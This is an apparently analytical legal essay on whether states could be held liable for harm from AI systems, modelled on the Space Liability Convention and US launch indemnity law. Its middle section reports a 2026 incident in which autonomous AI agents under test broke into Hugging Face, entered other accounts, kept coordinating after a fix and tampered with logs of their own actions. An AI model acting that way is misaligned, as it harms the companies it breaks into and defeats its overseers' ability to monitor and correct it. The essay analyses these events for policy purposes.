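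A state has a better chance of being paid for precautionary costs. Schwartz and Berlin think a state should recover the reasonable cost of preventing damage when the threat is clear and imminent, even if no damage has occurred. They imagine Cosmos debris floating in international waters towards the Canadian coast, and Canada paying to stop it before it arrives. They also mention a 1979 train accident in Mississauga, Ontario, where escaping chlorine forced the city to evacuate. Most of the gas turned out to have gone into the upper atmosphere, but nobody could live in the city until officials had checked.

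Suppose an escaped AI agent is attacking hospital networks in one country, and a neighbouring country disconnects its own hospitals for two days while contractors search them for the agent. On Schwartz and Berlin's reasoning, the neighbour could recover what it paid the contractors even if they found nothing. But it could recover nothing if a foreign laboratory had only found a forbidden capability in a model that was still securely contained, because the threat would not be imminent and general spending on cybersecurity would be too hard to attribute to one model. Haanappel's objection that the Convention does not cover prevention at all would also remain until a tribunal rejected it.

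### Harm that money cannot repair

If a model helped somebody release a pathogen, every resulting death would count as damage under the Convention, but the total compensation could be too large for the liable state to pay. Two million deaths at one million dollars each would come to two trillion dollars, more than almost any government spends in a year. The state would have to negotiate a much smaller sum, and no sum could meet Article XII's requirement to restore the victims to the condition they would have been in without the damage.

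Widely spread harm is difficult for a different reason. Schwartz and Berlin quote some commentators who read "impairment of health" broadly enough to include mental harm. But Schwartz and Berlin allow that the law should perhaps award only nominal damages for anxiety that is "both mild and widely shared", because nobody can work out fair compensation for it. The same problem would arise if an AI system slightly misled fifty million people.

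Once a victim has shown that some damage exists, uncertainty about the amount matters less. In the *Sapphire* arbitration, the arbitrator held that a claimant need not prove the exact damage when doing so is impossible, particularly if the other side's behaviour made it impossible. This would help a government that knew an AI system had erased tax records but could not tell how much revenue it had lost.

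If a model copies itself to unknown servers, nobody may be able to prove that every copy is gone. A government in this position would be wise to keep the right to make later claims, which Canada gave up when it settled over Cosmos 954. After an irreversible loss of control, nobody might be able to enforce a claim, so a treaty would have to attach its consequences to earlier and smaller crossings.

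### What a state could have claimed for the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives some idea of what a victim could base a claim on. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI agent gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the agent had altered the public models and datasets on its site. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, brought in outside investigators and informed the police. It did not know which model was behind the attack.

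Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had been testing them with reduced safeguards. The company later said the models had also entered four accounts on other services during the incident. Fortune (2026) confirmed that a second company, Modal Labs in New York, was affected.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's later technical report. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement the next day.

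Under a rule copied from the Liability Convention, no state could have claimed for the damage to Hugging Face. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model had attacked an American company. The United States would have been both the liable state and the victim's state, and the Convention leaves claims by a liable state's own nationals to domestic law. A foreign government could have claimed only if one of its people or companies had suffered damage, for example as the owner of one of the four accounts. According to OpenAI, the models only read data in two of those.

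If Hugging Face had been a foreign company, its government could have claimed the cost of hiring outside investigators and rebuilding machines as reasonable costs of limiting the damage, but only after persuading a tribunal that a compromised computer is damaged property. There was little else to claim for, because the stolen data were mainly answers to a test. The incident probably did too little harm to cross the red line on cyberattacks that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024, though a simple ban on unauthorised entry by AI systems would have covered it.

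Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for much more than a tribunal could have awarded. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, he wanted OpenAI to publish the agents' records and provide computing power worth $100 million, so that Hugging Face's users could build defences. The Convention only restores what the victim has lost, and it gives a claimant no right to the other side's records.

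The next victim may well be foreign. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing.

### Proving that the AI system caused the damage

Absolute liability removes the need to prove fault, but the claimant must still prove causation. *Whose Fault Is It?* (Chatzipanagiotis, 2020) divides causation into a factual test, whether the event was part of the chain that led to the damage, and a legal test, whether the damage was a foreseeable or reasonably close consequence. Under Article II of the Convention, a claimant only has to connect the space object with the damage.

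A piece of Cosmos 954 with Cyrillic lettering on it gave Canada much of the evidence it needed to trace the damage to its source. The victim of an AI system would need at least three kinds of evidence: its own network records of what the intruder did, something that identifies the model, and the developer's records of what that model was doing at the time.

Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, but it still could not identify the model involved. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* observes that a victim in that position cannot tell whether it is dealing with criminals, a foreign state or a laboratory running a test. Even identifying the model might not be enough, because the name of an open-weight model would not reveal who had used it.

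Only OpenAI had the rest of the evidence, and searching it was expensive. By early August the company had used AI to examine more than 7 billion logs, which cost an estimated 4 to 15 million dollars in computing, according to Fortune (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to review the incident, found that the agents had made a large effort to tamper with records of their own actions, so the logs had to be read with care. Forlini reports that OpenAI gave the two organisations about 1,300 transcripts and asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, although the events leading up to the breach had begun in May. A foreign government would have had no right to see even those transcripts.

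Human misuse complicates the chain of causation. If one of E's own citizens used a foreign model to attack E's power grid, the liable state could refuse to pay by invoking the Convention's one defence, which covers deliberate harm by the claimant's own people. If the attacker came from a third country, that defence would not apply, and the liable state would have to argue instead that the attacker, not the model, was the real cause.

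Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity, proposes a test for a similar problem, the responsibility of states that use AI in their own cyber operations. Intentions may be impossible to reconstruct when an AI system acts partly on its own, so Marques would ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable when the state deployed the system. If someone manipulated the system by known methods, that would not break the chain of causation, and only highly sophisticated or unprecedented interference might.

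Applied to private developers, this test would make it hard for a state to avoid liability for the misuse of a model that everyone knew was good at hacking. But it would also bring back some of the disputes that absolute liability is supposed to avoid, since the two governments would argue about what the developer should have expected. Factual causation could also be a problem. If five models from different states could have helped the attacker equally well, the state whose model was used could claim that the attack would have happened anyway. A treaty should rule out that argument, because any of the five states could make it if its model were the one used.

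### Fault when the AI system makes the decisions

A claimant would also have to prove fault under a due diligence rule, or under a treaty that copied the Convention's rule for damage in orbit. Chatzipanagiotis expects AI to make the orbital rule even harder to apply, because an AI system's decisions may be so unpredictable that the damage is not a foreseeable result of anything its operator did.

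If an AI system steered a satellite away from debris and into another country's satellite, the claimant would have to find a human failing, such as poor training data, too little testing or no way for a person to intervene, and show that it led to the manoeuvre. Chatzipanagiotis suggests human performance as a minimum standard: there would be fault if a reasonable person operating a conventional satellite would most likely have avoided the collision. Chatzipanagiotis concedes that this standard makes no sense for tasks beyond human ability and asks too little of systems that outperform people.

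The Hugging Face breach suggests that fault may sometimes be easier to find in how a company contains and monitors its AI systems than in the systems' decisions. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI resumed training in early July because it believed it had fixed an earlier problem with the agents. Two days later, the agents were coordinating again by other means. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. A claimant could argue that a careful company would have kept the training paused or watched the agents more closely. The claimant would not need to explain why the agents chose Hugging Face, but would know these facts only because OpenAI had disclosed them.

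### Drafting choices that would close the gaps

The simplest change would be to extend the definition of damage to lost data, loss of use and the reasonable cost of precautions. This still would not cover harmless crossings or solve the problems of proof.

A fixed payment for each crossing would let states claim even when nobody had suffered harm. The treaty would need to define what counts as one crossing. METR and Redwood found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. At $1 million per crossing, the payment would be $1 million if the treaty counted the incident once and $700 million if it counted each agent. Counting incidents seems more sensible, because a single agent can do as much damage as hundreds. If a crossing affected no particular country, the money could go into a common compensation fund. A fixed payment would also give governments a reason to hide crossings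 that their own developers found in testing. To discourage this, the treaty could cut the payment sharply, perhaps to a tenth, when a government reported the crossing within a few days.

A presumption of causation would help the claimant once harm had occurred. The claimant would have to show that the AI system had been active on its network and could cause that kind of damage. The other state would then have to prove that something else was responsible. The EU's product liability rules offer a precedent. Without evidence that the system was present, a government could blame any power cut on a well-known foreign model. The need for this evidence also means that a presumption would not have helped Hugging Face before 21 July, when it had no model to name.

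A duty to disclose would address that problem, but existing laws are a poor model for one. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach, and that even a mandatory report would have contained little more than a date and a short summary.

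They recommend requiring reports of the most serious events, such as a loss of control, before anyone suffers harm. A developer could send a brief notice at first and a full account later, so that reporting would not delay its response. The account would cover when the company detected the problem, how quickly it warned those affected and whether it had seen similar incidents before. Authorities would also need powers to investigate and rules to protect confidential information.

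These recommendations concern reports to a developer's own government. An AI treaty would have to require that government to pass the evidence on to the victim's government, or to an independent examiner if the developer's records contained trade secrets. If the developer's government refused, the tribunal could presume that the missing records would have supported the claim. Developers would also have to keep their logs at least until the deadline for claims had passed.

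## Would states accept the rule, and would it change what they do?

Each of these additions would help victims but give governments that expect to face claims another reason not to sign. The space powers did agree to pay without proof of fault, even though they knew that most claims would be against them, but their reasons may not apply to AI.

### How the space powers came to accept liability

The Space Review's *The Outer Space Treaty at 50* (2017) quotes a Soviet draft that reserved all space activities "solely and exclusively" for states. Article VI of the treaty instead let American companies into space on condition that their government answered for them. The United States accepted that condition because it wanted private enterprise in space.

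Agreement on compensation took much longer. The United States proposed a liability convention in June 1962 (SSI), and the UN General Assembly endorsed the final text on 29 November 1971 (*The Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, 2016). An AI treaty proposed in December 2026 would be ready in 2036 if it took as long. Hailbronner's *Liability for Damage Caused by Spacecraft* (1970), which follows the talks up to 1969, describes Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty as a compromise that put off all the major questions.

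Delegates broadly agreed on absolute liability for damage on the ground. Hungary, whose positions were close to the Soviet Union's, proposed an exception for natural disasters but offered to drop it when other delegates called the term too vague.

The delegates disagreed much more about how much a state could owe. Of the five drafts, only the American one set a cap. The American delegate pointed out that other multilateral liability agreements all had one. A 1960 convention on nuclear accidents capped liability at 15 million dollars, and American agreements on port visits by the nuclear ship *Savannah* capped it at 500 million. India's delegate replied that the nuclear conventions came with rules on safety and inspection, whereas nobody knew what precautions launching states would take. Most countries opposed the cap.

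They also disagreed about enforcement. Western governments wanted a third party to settle any dispute that negotiations could not, but the Soviet and Hungarian delegates rejected both an arbitration commission and the International Court of Justice. Hungary proposed a committee with equal numbers from each side, which Hailbronner thought could never reach a final decision. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted to leave nuclear damage to a separate convention. The Soviet and Hungarian delegates also wanted to calculate compensation under the launching state's own law. Hailbronner objected that a launching state could then pass a law to reduce what it owed.

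The United States wanted a cap on liability but didn't get one. The Convention also covers nuclear damage, which the Soviet Union had wanted to exclude, and that exclusion could have kept Cosmos 954 out of the Convention. But every launching state kept the right to reject an award, which probably made unlimited liability easier to accept.

### Why the bargain is harder for AI

No state can offer a similar concession for AI. Private companies already build the most capable models, and no foreign government can make their right to do so depend on their home government accepting liability. A government that agreed to pay for these companies' accidents would want something else in return, such as access to foreign markets or early warning of other countries' accidents.

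The space negotiators also had almost no private industry to consider. Sandler (2025) writes in *Governing Outer Space* that only three states had launched satellites when the space treaties were designed, and that governments were the only actors. By the end of 1971, Japan, China and Britain had also launched satellites. Hailbronner complained in 1970 that delegates assumed only states would operate in space. He expected many private launches, and thought companies might then have to bear the primary liability, with their states as backup. An AI treaty would affect large companies from its first day, and they would lobby against any clause whose costs their governments might pass on to them.

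The possible losses from AI are larger too. In the 1960s, half a billion dollars could serve as a ceiling on liability for a nuclear accident, while the worst breaches of AI red lines could cost more than any government could pay. The United States wanted a cap on liability for rocket damage and would have a stronger reason to want one for AI.

Rival states can still agree on a treaty, as the superpowers did on space during the Cold War. But paying for fallen debris would not have slowed either superpower's space programme much. If a liability rule were strict enough to make AI developers delay their models, each government would see it as a handicap, especially if its main rival did not join.

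Hailbronner saw the talks of the 1960s partly as a conflict between space powers that wanted to limit liability and smaller countries that considered themselves potential victims. The division over AI would probably be similar, with the United States and China expecting to be defendants and most other countries expecting to be claimants. But the two powers could also be victims of each other's systems, which gives them some reason to want a remedy.

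A treaty written mainly by states that expect to make claims might achieve little. Sandler notes that only a handful of states ratified the 1979 Moon Agreement, none of them a spacefaring power. A liability treaty for AI could likewise attract dozens of states likely to be harmed but none with a leading AI developer.

An AI treaty could follow the space treaties by starting with a short article on liability and leaving the cap and the definition of damage to later meetings. States accepted liability for space activities in one short article in 1967 and settled the details almost five years later. For today's gaps in space law, Sandler proposes regular meetings of the Outer Space Treaty's parties, who could agree on the meaning of its terms without amending it. The danger with an AI treaty is that governments would sign the short article and never agree on the rest.

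### How American launch law passes liability on

The Liability Convention leaves each government to decide how much of the cost to pass on to its companies. American law matters most because American commercial providers carried out 154 launches in 2024, nearly 60 per cent of the world total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025).

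Since 1984 a company has needed a federal licence to launch from the United States, and American companies need one to launch anywhere else. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally has 180 days to decide on an application. It reviews the danger to the public, the payload, the environmental effects and any conflict with national security, foreign policy or international obligations. It also checks that the company can pay for the damage it might do. The FAA can inspect sites, suspend a licence and impose fines of up to 100,000 dollars per violation for each day it continues. In 2024 it proposed fining SpaceX 633,009 dollars over two launches.

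The company must have insurance, or show that it has the money, to cover the "maximum probable loss", which is the largest loss the FAA reasonably expects. For claims by outsiders, the requirement is usually far below the legal maximum of 500 million dollars. OHS Online's *Commercial Space Launch Indemnification Outdated* (2012) reports an average of about 99 million. The calculation leaves out very unlikely losses. For one class, federal regulations (eCFR) exclude any with a probability below one in 100,000. If a regulator used the same method for AI, the worst red-line crossings might not affect the insurance requirement.

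The government provides an indemnity for claims above the insurance, meaning it promises to pay them on the company's behalf. Cackley describes three layers in testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

| Layer | Who pays a successful claim against the company | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The company or its insurer | The maximum probable loss, up to $500 million |
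| Second | The federal government, if Congress votes the money | Up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars |
| Third | The company, which need not insure this part | Everything above the second layer |

The limit of the second layer rises with inflation. GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012) put it at about 2.7 billion dollars by 2012, and GAO later put it at 3.1 billion for 2017. American prices have since risen by roughly a third, so the limit is now probably about 4 billion. The indemnity is temporary, but Congress keeps renewing it. SpaceNews reported that a defence bill at the end of 2024 extended it to September 2028.

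The indemnity does not cover damage caused by the company's wilful misconduct, according to the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*. Under a similar exclusion for AI, a developer that knowingly crossed a red line would lose the government's indemnity.

The Code also requires the company's insurance to protect the government, so the insurer should pay the first part of any claim against the United States under the Convention. But the Code's insurance and indemnity sections give the government no express right to recover the rest from the company. Suppose a private rocket insured for 100 million dollars does 6 billion dollars of damage abroad. If the victims sue the company in an American court and win, the insurer pays 100 million, the government pays about 4 billion, and the company pays the remaining 1.9 billion if it has the money. If the victims' government claims under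 the Convention instead, the United States owes the full 6 billion, of which the insurer covers 100 million and taxpayers may have to cover the other 5.9 billion.

By contrast, Britain's Outer Space Act 1986 requires operators to indemnify the government against such claims, usually up to a limit set in the licence.

### Better supervision or a transfer to taxpayers

One reading of this history is that liability made governments supervise their companies. The Congressional Research Service says that treaty obligations partly motivated the 1988 law that introduced the insurance requirement and the indemnity. Lulu Makapela, in the collection by Bratu and colleagues, argues that because states are exposed to liability, they need to exercise the utmost care and supervision, and need insurance that protects them from their companies' debts. She adds that the cost of this insurance can keep newcomers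 out, particularly in developing countries.

The other reading is that the indemnity moved the risk to taxpayers. A U.S. Senate report describes it as "risk sharing", but companies pay nothing for it under the Code's insurance and indemnity sections. Competition encourages governments to offer generous indemnities. According to OHS Online, GAO found in 2012 that China, France and Russia offered unlimited indemnity. Companies might therefore have lost business if their government had made them bear every loss. By 2012, the American indemnity had cost taxpayers nothing, because no claim had exceeded a company's insurance.

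The treaties clearly influenced who pays, but there is much less evidence that they made launches safer. Many of the people the FAA's rules protect are Americans who live near launch sites and have no claim under the Convention. Congress would probably have regulated private rockets without any treaty, as it regulates airliners. It is also unclear whether the division of costs is right. In 2015 Congress told the FAA to check that its insurance calculation was fair to both taxpayers and companies, but GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) found that the FAA's evaluation did not fully meet the requirements.

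Taxpayers' share could be even larger for AI. Once a launch company's insurance period ends, the government covers eligible claims from the first dollar, up to the same limit, under federal regulations (eCFR). Somebody might misuse an open-weight model years after its release, so taxpayers would bear most of the risk unless the insurance lasted as long as the model remained dangerous.

### What a government would expect to pay

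Liability can change a government's conduct only if the government expects to pay. Its expected payment is

*E = p × L × i × s*,

where *p* is the probability of a crossing, *L* the loss it would cause abroad, *i* the chance that the victim identifies the liable state, and *s* the share of the loss that this state pays. A precaution that lowers the probability by *Δp* saves the government money if it costs less than *Δp × L × i × s*.

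The figures in this example are invented, except for two values of *s*. Suppose a country's developers have a 2 per cent chance each year of crossing a red line and causing 40 billion dollars of damage abroad, which makes the expected damage 800 million dollars a year. Inspections costing 150 million a year would halve the probability and so prevent 400 million in expected damage. They are well worth the money if everyone's losses count.

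The only available recovery rates come from the Cosmos 954 case, in which Canada received about 50 per cent of its claim and 21 per cent of its full cost. The table shows how much the inspections would reduce the government's expected payments.

| Chance of identifying the state | Share of the loss paid | Saving per year | More than the $150 million cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $400 million | Yes |
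| 50% | 100% | $200 million | Yes |
| 100% | 50% | $200 million | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | $100 million | No |
| 100% | 21% | $84 million | No |
| 50% | 21% | $42 million | No |

The inspections save the government money only if *i × s* is greater than 0.375. If the state pays half the loss, victims must be able to identify it more than 75 per cent of the time. If it pays only 21 per cent, even perfect identification is not enough. Canada's claim left out salaries and equipment it was already paying for. A treaty that let victims claim for these could strengthen deterrence without changing how hard the two sides bargain.

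One settlement over a government satellite is a poor basis for predicting *s*, and the share would probably fall as the bill grew. The calculation leaves out damage at home, which already gives governments a reason to inspect. The developer might also bear most of the cost of inspections, so a finance ministry could favour them even in the case shown in the table's last row. But a government might count the delay to its own companies as a cost. If it valued that delay at 2 billion dollars a year, none of the savings in the table would be enough to justify inspections.

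The developer's own incentive could be much weaker. Suppose its government required 500 million dollars of insurance, the most that American launch law requires, and paid everything above that itself. With a 50 per cent chance of identification, the insurer would expect to pay about 5 million dollars a year. Halving the probability of a crossing would save 2.5 million, far less than the 150 million that the inspections cost. State liability would then affect the developer mainly through the conditions of its licence.

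### Government positions in December 2026

Britain has the most ambitious current plan for an international agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to conclude during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham: We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

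- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails do not include compensation or state liability, although incident reports could help a future claimant. Their wording is also too broad for a liability rule, because a tribunal would struggle to decide whether a system had done "what we want". Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish more detailed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. It has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

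Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law. That order makes sense for common safety standards, but if a state were held liable without a national law in place, its government would have no clear way to pass the cost on to its developers.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

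The American president, Donald Trump, has shown little interest in binding rules. Asked in September about regulating advanced AI, he said he would "leave it exactly where it is", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). During his visit to Washington that month, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control. His statement is more supportive of red lines, but it does not commit China to a binding rule, let alone to paying for its companies' accidents.

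The two governments have nevertheless agreed on some smaller steps. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September they decided to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. At a further summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

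AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This resembles a red line on how AI is used. It would apply to the two governments' own armed forces, so it would not test whether either government would accept responsibility for a private company's actions.

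No government is publicly known to have proposed making states liable for what private AI systems do. The nearest official proposals are the bills in the US Congress that would make developers liable. Governments may not have considered state liability yet, since most are still discussing whether to have binding rules.

### What would show that states accept the rule

The clearest sign that states would accept the rule would be a draft treaty in which the United States or China proposed to accept liability for its own private developers. The same draft from a country without such developers would show only that likely claimants like the idea. A promise made before any accident would also be some evidence, as NASA's was before Skylab fell. So would a payment after an accident abroad, if the government said it was paying because the developer was under its jurisdiction.

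National law might provide earlier evidence. If a government required AI developers to buy insurance that also protected the government against foreign claims, it would presumably expect such claims. American launch law already requires this kind of insurance.

The terms a state accepted would matter as much as whether it signed. A government that accepted capped liability and binding awards would be promising less money than the space powers did in 1971, but victims could rely on the promise more. That promise might be worth more to them than unlimited liability from a government that could reject every award.

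To find out whether liability changes conduct, researchers would need to compare governments inside a liability treaty with similar ones outside it. They could check which governments hired more inspectors, refused more licences or raised insurance requirements after the treaty took effect. This comparison is hard to make in space law because the countries that launch the most rockets all belong to the Liability Convention. An AI treaty that only some of the developers' home countries joined would protect victims less, but it would allow the comparison.
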